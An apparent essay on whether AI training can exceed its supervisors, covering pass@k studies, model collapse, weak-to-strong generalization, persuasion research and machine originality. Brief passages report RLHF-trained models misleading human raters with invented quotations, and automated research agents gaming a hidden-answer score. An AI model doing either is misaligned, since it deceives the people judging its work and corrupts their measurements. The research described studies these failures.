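Imagine a test of ten problems. A base model has a 2% chance of solving any of them on each attempt. Training raises this to 90% on seven problems but lowers it to zero on the other three:

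| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants an answer. In 256 attempts at each problem, the base model produces about five right answers and 251 wrong ones, which doesn't help a person who can't tell them apart. But the base model can solve three problems that the trained model no longer can.

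*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another case, training raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

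A base model might get some of its right answers by luck, so Yue's team read the reasoning behind them. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. Programs that pass a full set of tests are also unlikely to be lucky guesses. The team then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it was already likely to write solutions of that kind. That test used only two problems, so it adds little evidence. The team concluded that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and are bounded by it.

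Yue's team did find one method that extended the range of problems a model could solve, which was training it on a stronger model's written solutions. The trained model outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. In these experiments, imitation added new abilities and learning from results didn't, the opposite of what Silver and Sutton would lead one to expect. This kind of imitation does require that a stronger model already exist.

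*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that each reply to Yue and colleagues changes a different condition. Researchers on ProRL, a 2025 project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, changed the length of training. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The original model failed some puzzles however many attempts it had, while the trained model solved them nearly every time. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the range of problems the model could solve shrank after training, as Yue's team would have predicted.

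Longer training doesn't help indefinitely. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL's progress stalled at about 3,000 steps and resumed when the model made 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. The average mathematics score then rose only slightly, from 61.7 to 62.9. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, compared models before and after training. At the numbers of attempts they used, more questions were solved only before training than only after it.

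Making a model more reliable can be enough to let it solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If training raises the rate to 70% per step, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. After the researchers trained models on single operations in four artificial kinds of algebra, the models could solve problems of up to five operations that they had hardly ever solved before.

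The 0.2% model would have about a 27% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts and about a 92% chance in 1,024, although they describe it as practically incapable of this. The gap between the two models is much wider with ten steps. The less reliable model would almost certainly fail in 1,024 attempts, while the more reliable one would usually succeed within a hundred. Training had only made familiar steps more reliable, but that matters because most serious work in mathematics or programming has far more than ten steps.

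Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give better evidence of something new, because they knew everything their model had seen. They trained it from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. For example, if one rule turns *ae* into *c* and another turns *bc* into *a*, the model can shorten *bae* to *bc* and then to *a*. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. During this second stage, it began to turn *bae* into *a* in a single step. It had never seen such combined steps in training, and it later reused many of them. On the hardest problems, the model failed in all 1,024 attempts before this stage, but afterward it could reliably find a solution within 16.

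The problems were hard only because the step-by-step solution was too long to fit within the model's 256-token limit. With more room, the original model might have solved some of them. Still, people also progress by turning a series of steps into one, as when a student stops writing out every line of algebra. The result also held for an existing language model, which learned shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits and applied them to a pattern it had never needed in training.

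Tools change the problem again, because a model that can search for information may need the result of one search to choose the next one. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with questions such as the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 out of 100, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. Zhai's team present this as a real expansion of what the model can do, but the trained model gained five problems and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same problems solved only 73. Results on mathematics, which the training had left out, showed no net change.

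By October 2026 the evidence was mixed, sometimes even for the same model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts usually fell on mathematics tests, but rose from 34% to 51% on a planning puzzle called BoxNet. After training, the model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's attempts compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's 16 attempts used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range in which an item could be.

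Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model couldn't do this. A strategy that it used in 2% of attempts would be absent from all 16 about 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a change in how often a model uses its existing strategies could explain both the gains and the losses. The model solves more problems if training makes a rare but useful strategy common, and fewer if training suppresses one.

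Much of the disagreement depends on what it means for an ability to be "already there". A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually solve every problem. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero played at random before training, so every brilliant game it later played was already possible. With about 250 legal moves per turn, though, its chance of producing a particular 200-move game was roughly one in 10^480. Training only made those games more likely, but that doesn't mean the random network could already play Go.

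Whether training has given a model a new ability depends on how rarely the model succeeded before. A model that goes from a 2% success rate to 90% has become more reliable, but one that starts at one in a trillion has acquired an ability by any ordinary standard. Most recorded changes in language models look more like the first case, though the letter-rewriting experiment and some of ProRL's puzzles are closer to the second. Over long training, changes of the first kind can add up to the second only if each stage produces a few successes for the next to build on. When a stage produces none, outside help can restart the process. Cai and colleagues gave models a stronger model's solutions to about twenty problems per round, chosen from those at the edge of the models' reach, and then trained the models by trial and error. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for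 the base models, while ordinary training left it about the same.

These experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, so the results may not hold for a model like Astra. The companies with the strongest systems don't usually publish such comparisons.

Even if Yue's team are right, their result doesn't establish the ceiling claim. It would mean that a trained model is limited to what its base model can occasionally do, which isn't the same as what people can do. A base model combines knowledge from more people than anyone could read, and some of its rare successes may be solutions no person has found. A mechanical check could pick those out, and training could make them routine. However, better pass@k scores don't show depth of thought. For example, some of the model's answers newly used binary search, which is a standard programming technique.

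### Training on unchecked output

In all these methods, a model learns from text that it wrote itself, which is safe because the text is checked. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text without checking it, and repeated the process. The output deteriorated. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

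Rare things disappear first. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand mentions some unusual fact, and that a model which has learned this perfectly writes a thousand sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, the next model never learns the fact, and no later model can recover it. The same thing happens with numbers. If someone draws M numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws M more from that one, and so on, the expected variance after n rounds is

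σₙ² = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ σ₀²

where σ₀² is the variance of the original curve. With 100 numbers per round, only about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, though nobody has made a mistake at any point. In a language model, the first things to go would include minority opinions like Wegener's.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this happens because each generation throws away the earlier data. In practice, people add generated text to the web without deleting what was there before. When Gerstgrasser's team kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, their models didn't collapse. They also analysed a simple statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error after n generations is at most the first generation's error multiplied by

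1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. Shumailov's team had likewise found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

So future models can avoid collapse even though the web contains machine-written text. But keeping the old data only prevents a loss, whereas checking a model's attempts adds new information by showing which ones were right.

Checking only the final answer can miss invalid reasoning. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained their letter-rewriting model to copy its own successful attempts. This worked well at first and then stalled, because some of those attempts had reached the right letter through invalid steps, which the model copied too. Reinforcement learning did better because it also used the failed attempts. Invalid steps were more common in those than in the successful ones, so training made invalid steps less likely.

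### How much human text is left

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world's stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use. The true figure could plausibly be a third as large or three times as large. Epoch expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

For comparison, Alibaba reported that it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, some of them generated by other models. If the largest training sets doubled every year from that size, they would reach 288 trillion tokens in 2028. Most leading companies no longer disclose how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how close they are.

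Silver and Sutton put the limit nearer than this because they count only data that could still improve a strong system. Most of what remains on the web could not. For example, a model trained on a thousand explanations of long division gains little from another thousand.

Developers who run out of new public text could keep using what they have, so their models would not get worse. But they could no longer improve models just by adding more public text. They could still license private archives, use more video, or find ways to learn more from each page. Training models on their own attempts can also replace some of what is missing, mainly in subjects like mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

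## Where human judgement is the only check

No software can tell whether an essay, a legal strategy or a theory of free will is any good. If a model improves through feedback on which of its attempts succeeded, its progress should depend on how well someone or something can judge those attempts. This suggests a testable version of the ceiling claim, namely that a system's limits depend on its supervision. Systems should then surpass the best people first in fields where a machine can check the answer. Where only people can check, systems should improve until they reach the level of their judges and then stall.

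Silver and Sutton make nearly the same point when they write that experts who judge a proposal before anyone has tried it limit how well the system can perform. "The judges' level" here means the best work the judges can recognise as good, which may be well above the best they can produce.

### What a rater rewards

RLHF trains a model towards outputs that raters approve of. Suppose that, for a hard question about tax, raters approve 90% of correct answers they can follow, 60% of convincing wrong answers, and 30% of correct answers they can't follow. Training favours the clear correct answer if there is one. But if every correct answer is too complicated for the raters, training favours the convincing wrong one, and more training makes the model give it more consistently.

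Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that something like this happens in practice. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They knew the right answers, but rewarded the models using stand-ins for human approval. These were reward models for the story questions and the two easiest tests for the programs, because people checking a program tend to write only a few simple tests. They then paid people to evaluate the models' answers, allowing three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

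After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly ever more correct. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%, and with one of the reward models for stories, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The story models defended wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that people found believable. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

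In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this study and found serious problems. The training software cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but stayed near chance when the newer model was trained on the shortened stories.

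They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that training for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. But the original study is now poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It shows only that a model learns to sound right when neither it nor its judge has the facts. Human raters can be in a similar position. The evaluators in the original study had the whole story but only three minutes, and reading it at 250 words a minute would have taken about fifteen minutes.

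### Supervisors weaker than their students

Judging work is often easier than producing it, but this varies between fields. Finding the flaw in a long argument can take longer than writing the argument.

Pooling many people's ratings also cancels out scattered mistakes, much as pooling weak players' moves did in chess. If 101 raters each pick the better of two essays 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority picks the better essay about 98% of the time. A reward model does some of this averaging when it learns from thousands of comparisons. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for confident prose.

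A strong model may also understand what its raters were trying to reward better than their ratings show. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of the human rater. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

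PGR = (weakly supervised score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

For example, suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 70% after learning from the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is 80%. The strong model has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half of the gap. If it had only matched its supervisor's 60%, the PGR would be zero.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. Recovery improved when the student was also rewarded for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, typical recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is the task most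 like rating an essay.

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to pretraining. The strong student model has already learned the relevant concepts, so the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which one to apply. The student also learns some of the supervisor's mistakes, and with unlimited data it would copy the supervisor perfectly. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as training continued. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective, and advises against training too long on weak labels.

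Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a supervisor altogether. Their method has a model label a set of examples itself and searches for the labels with the highest score on

U = α · P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is high when the labels all follow a single concept the model already has, such as truth. I counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets how much P matters.

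One task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. A model trained on its own labels was right 80% of the time, as was one trained on the correct answers. The method failed when the task was to match the researchers' undisclosed preference for poems that mention the sun, because that preference wasn't part of the model's existing concept of a good poem. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with them, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. A reward model gave these scores, so they don't show how people would have rated the assistant.

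Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, kept the weak teacher but trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is right. The student learns only from the labels with the highest estimated chance of being right. In one test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% before this training and 80.9% after it, compared with 81.2% when it learned from correct answers. In mathematics, the method also came close to the results of training on correct answers, with a teacher that solved under 5% of the competition problems used as a test.

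Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 96% here. By Burns's measure, the student would have recovered 81% of the gap before any training. So percentages from different studies can't be compared directly. The small network also needs examples with known answers. These examples can come from another set of problems, but the method works less well when the type of question changes, for instance from multiple choice to chess. To use the method, a philosopher would first have to find a large set of philosophical questions with agreed answers.

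Anthropic researchers have begun to automate work on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents, which could submit predictions and see their PGR, reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked with small models, and one of their best ideas gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents also gamed the score by changing one prediction at a time to work out the hidden answers. The researchers say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have.

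### From proofs to philosophy

Most fields combine questions that a machine can settle with others that only people can judge:

| Field | What a machine can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a formal proof is valid | Whether the theorem is interesting |
| Code | Whether the program passes its tests | Whether others can understand and maintain it |
| Essays | Spelling, and whether quotations match their sources | Whether the essay is worth reading |
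| Philosophy | Whether a formalised argument is valid | Whether its premises are true |

Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems fits the first prediction, since answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check. In programming, both automated tests and people can check the same work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but METR's researchers reviewed the passing code and found none of it ready to use without changes. The model did better on what a machine could check, which is consistent with the claim, though current models may have narrowed this gap.

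Machine learning papers also involve both kinds of question, because a program can measure a result but reviewers decide whether it matters. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) scored papers by AI agents and papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference. Papers by Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 5.45, between the rejected human papers at 5.34 and the accepted ones at 5.59. By this measure Claude Code looks close to the human level, but the measure is imprecise, because it puts accepted and rejected papers only a quarter of a point apart.

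Results for creative writing depend on who is judging. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-experts rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by writers such as Shakespeare and Plath. They suggested that readers preferred ChatGPT partly because its poems were easier to understand. A model trained on these ratings would learn to write simple poems. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared AI systems with trained writers at imitating the style of well-known authors. When the systems had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's versions.

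So a system can surpass trained writers, in expert judges' opinion, without any mechanical check. This is consistent with the second prediction, because the experts could still recognise the better passage. But it shows that the level at which a system should stall may be higher than most people's own skill.

Philosophy has no agreed way to measure how good a philosopher is, so nobody can currently say whether models have stalled below the best ones. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and mixed its answers to ten questions with Dennett's own. Experts on Dennett picked his answer out of five about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for guessing. This tests resemblance to Dennett, so an answer better than his would have counted as a failure. A panel of philosophers could not simply mark the answers as right or wrong either, because philosophers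 disagree. In a 2020 survey, about 59% of them favoured the view that free will is compatible with determinism, and most of the others held views that contradict it. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn which view is popular.

### Out-persuading the experts

Persuasion looks like a clear counterexample, since only people can be persuaded and AI systems already persuade them better than experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

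The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat, and the AI systems shifted them by a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them reduced its lead to 4.1 points. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

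Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. The limits also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. Whether people felt their partner had made things up had almost no connection with how often the partner's claims were false.

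These results count against the simplest form of the supervision claim, that a system can't surpass people where human judgement is the only measure. But this study measures how far a participant's opinion moves, not whether she can judge an argument's quality. If her opinion moves by ten points, the persuader has succeeded, and she can't be mistaken about that the way a rater can be mistaken about a proof. Persuasion is therefore more like a game with a known result. Human approval also rewards what a persuader is meant to do, whereas a model meant to tell the truth can earn approval with false claims.

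The study gives little reason to think that the systems understand people more deeply than a champion debater does, because without their speed they were only as persuasive as the debaters. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The study covers only text conversations between strangers, and human persuaders might do better face to face or with friends.

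### Data, money and unrecognised work

Data, rather than checking, might explain why mathematics and code advanced faster. The total amount of text can't be the reason, because people have written far more ordinary prose than mathematics. But the right data does matter. In the experiment with authors' complete works, more text by an author improved the imitations without any better judge. In mathematics and programming, the two explanations are hard to separate because a checker also produces data. Every attempt that passes a test becomes a new example that developers can trust.

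Investment is another possible explanation. Companies can sell programming tools, so they have reason to spend heavily on training models to program. But they also employ thousands of people to improve chatbots' ordinary answers, and Go programs became superhuman although playing Go made little money. Being able to check results probably attracts some of the investment too, since a company can see whether its spending on a programming model has worked. A fair test would compare fields with similar data and spending but different means of checking, and nobody seems to have done this.

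People may also fail to notice superhuman work where they can't verify it. Imagine a model that is better than anyone at both mathematics and philosophy. A proof checker accepts its proofs, so mathematicians have to take even the strangest ones seriously. Philosophers have no such checker, so they admire the arguments they can follow and dismiss the rest as obscure. The model would appear superhuman at mathematics but only good at philosophy. The supervision claim predicts the same result for a model that really is better at mathematics. Failures in philosophy are also harder to notice, because philosophers may praise a bad argument, whereas a checker would reject a bad proof.

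The order in which AI systems have surpassed people in different fields is therefore weak evidence for the claim. The experiments with weak supervisors are better evidence because the researchers knew the right answers and kept them out of the training. Student models regularly outperformed their supervisors, so a judge's level isn't a fixed limit, though better supervision usually still helped. Most of the tasks were also ones some people can do well, and the strong models had been pretrained on those people's work. Burns and colleagues warn that abilities no person has ever shown may be harder to draw out.

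Researchers could get closer to such cases by asking experts to rate a model's scientific proposals now, then comparing the ratings with experimental results ten years later. If the proposals that experts rated lowest turned out to be right unusually often, the model would have outperformed its judges. Geologists in the 1920s would have rated Wegener's theory of continental drift poorly, but measurements of the sea floor later supported it. This method may not work for philosophy, where such measurements may never be available.

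## Originality and depth in mathematics and science

An old objection holds that a machine could never have had an idea like Wegener's. Ada Lovelace raised it in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. But she also suggested in the notes that it might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form.

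Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. If she meant that a machine can never do anything really new, he asked how people could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown from what they were taught. If she meant that a machine can never surprise us, he said that machines often surprised him because he failed to work out what they would do. He expected critics to answer that such surprises came from his own mind and were no credit to the machine, and they would have a point, since a roll of the dice can surprise us too.

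Turing's better argument was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. AlphaGo Zero's programmers knew exactly what procedure it followed, but they couldn't have predicted which corner sequences it would come to prefer. Lovelace was right that a computer carries out its instructions, but the results can still contain things its programmers didn't know.

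### Four abilities

Originality includes at least four abilities: solving a hard, already stated problem, forming a new concept, explaining why something is true, and choosing a question worth asking. People often show one without the others. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. He almost certainly couldn't prove it, but he had chosen a superb question, which occupied mathematicians for more than 350 years.

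In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved a conjecture from 1852 that four colours are enough for any map. They used a computer to check almost two thousand cases. Many mathematicians were disappointed, because a long list of cases doesn't explain why the number is four. By contrast, around 1830 Évariste Galois used a new concept, the group of an equation's symmetries, to work out which equations a formula can solve. Physicists and chemists now use groups for problems he never considered.

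The solution to a stated problem is therefore evidence of depth only if it needed a new concept, explanation or question.

### Believing against the evidence

Two business-school professors argue that AI can't produce new knowledge because it can't disagree with its data. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, reason roughly as follows:

1. A system that learns from data holds beliefs in proportion to the evidence in that data.
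2. Important new knowledge often begins with a belief that the existing evidence doesn't support.
3. So such a system can't originate that knowledge.

They call a mismatch between belief and evidence a *data-belief asymmetry*, and their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than fifty pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin agreed that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's machine failed, and *The New York Times* estimated that human flight would take another one to ten million years. Wilbur Wright, however, wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

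This belief led the Wrights to look for different data. They studied how birds hold their wings when they turn, whereas LeConte had studied how much birds weigh. They divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering, and investigated why earlier machines had failed at each. They found that the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high, so they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves. Felin and Holweg argue that the Wrights used their theory of flight to decide which experiments to do, and that the experiments then produced the missing evidence.

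This is a good description of what a theory does for an investigator. But the evidence was less one-sided against flight than the example suggests. Lilienthal made about two thousand glides before he died in a crash, and in 1896 Langley's unmanned, steam-powered model flew for more than half a mile. Someone who gave these facts proper weight could reasonably have thought that human flight was possible. The Wrights disagreed less with the data than with eminent scientists about which data mattered.

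Investigators also don't have to believe an idea to test it. An idea with a 2% chance of being right is worth testing if being right would be worth more than fifty times the cost of the test. A machine that assigned probabilities strictly according to the evidence could still run thousands of experiments on ideas it rated improbable. Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked an example in which the unpopular belief was correct, and that it is hard to tell in advance which unpopular beliefs are delusions. Inventors of perpetual motion machines, for example, also ignored the evidence, and they were wrong.

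*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024) objects that a model's opinions depend on the role a user gives it. Claude 3 Sonnet answered that an ordinary table isn't conscious, but when told to be a creative scientist, it defended the possibility that tables have some faint awareness. So a model can easily state a belief that goes against the evidence, but stating a promising one is much harder, and here a person chose both the question and the contrarian role. The review's stronger objection is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, so a model that can learn which word should come next might also learn which action should.

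Felin debated this with Felipe Csaszar, a fellow strategy scholar, in the set of essays *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). Csaszar says that people, too, learn only from past experience, and that a rough method of judging ideas can achieve a lot when a computer applies it to millions of them. Felin answers that nearly all combinations of known ideas are useless, and that without a theory nothing makes one of them stand out. Swanson had to solve this problem when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. Csaszar's argument depends on how well the rough method judges ideas.

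The draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared human and model forecasts for 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. All of the projects had started after the models' training data ended. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked about 79% of pairs of projects correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. A model that learned only from the past can therefore predict new cases better than experienced managers do.

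But a forecast isn't a theory, and a method that forecasts ordinary cases well may forecast extraordinary ones poorly. Felin cites Bonelli's study of investors who adopted machine-learning tools. These investors chose more companies that resembled earlier successes and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, enormous successes.

Felin and Holweg's first premise fits a base model that gives its most probable answer, but not a system that acts and learns from the results, because that system can learn to choose moves that its earlier data counted against.

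### Conjecturing explanations

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that creativity consists in conjecturing new explanations. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that scientists guess at theories and then criticise their guesses, rather than deriving theories from observations. He argues that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. In a Greek myth, winter is caused by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter spends part of each year in the underworld, but another god's anger would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because it accounts for the length of the days as well as the cold and implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter.

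In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Deutsch recalls seeing thousands of dates in which the year began with 19. A learner that only extended this pattern would have expected 19 again on 1 January 2000. Deutsch expected 20, because he understood how calendars work. He still believes that some program must be able to do what people do, including being creative, because brains obey the laws of physics and a computer can in principle simulate any physical process. But he thinks that nobody knows how to write such a program, and that making programs better at extending patterns won't produce it.

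Deutsch's calendar example shows less than he wants it to. A model trained on enough old newspapers would have seen 1799 followed by 1800 and 1899 by 1900, and could predict the change to 2000 by extending that pattern. Good prediction sometimes requires knowledge of the underlying process, as it did for the Othello model, but the networks that predicted planetary orbits did so without it. Deutsch also largely doesn't explain where conjectures come from. If some of them are little better than random variations, and criticism then eliminates the bad ones, a machine that makes many guesses and discards the failures is already doing something similar.

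In a public conversation in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine a future model that had solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so, including why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would change his mind. This is a demanding standard, since the model would have to choose the problem and explain its work as well as find the solution.

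### A proof that nobody has learned much from

Machines have done best on problems that people have already stated. In July 2025 the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath problem collection, was about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, later corrected the tier and reduced it to 43 problems. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The people who wrote these problems already knew the answers, however, so an open problem is a better test if it really is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of these problems online, explained that he had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

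The Navier–Stokes problem was certainly open. The equations describe how a fluid such as water or air moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure divided by its density, and ν is its viscosity, or internal friction. The term (u · ∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion, and νΔu describes how friction smooths it out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for determining whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether the speed somewhere in the fluid can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

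Conservation of energy can't rule out blowup, even though a fluid has only a finite amount of energy. If u(x, t) satisfies the equations, so does λu(λx, λ²t) for any positive number λ. With λ = 10, this is a copy of the flow that is ten times smaller, moves ten times faster and develops a hundred times sooner. Energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed, so the copy has 100/1,000, or a tenth, of the original's energy. Suppose a flow could keep turning into smaller copies of itself. If the first stage took one second, the next would take a hundredth of a second and the one after it a ten-thousandth. All the stages together would take just over a second, while the speed grew without limit and the energy needed kept falling. This doesn't show that any actual solution behaves this way.

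On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes how the company produced it. About 100 AI agents first spent some 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Then roughly 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof gives a solution to the equations in which a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy remains finite.

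Four tokens are roughly three words, so someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 700 years to read the agents' output. The agents therefore did much more work than any mathematician could. They must also have had good ways of telling which steps were promising, because the number of possible 166-page manuscripts is far too large for a blind search.

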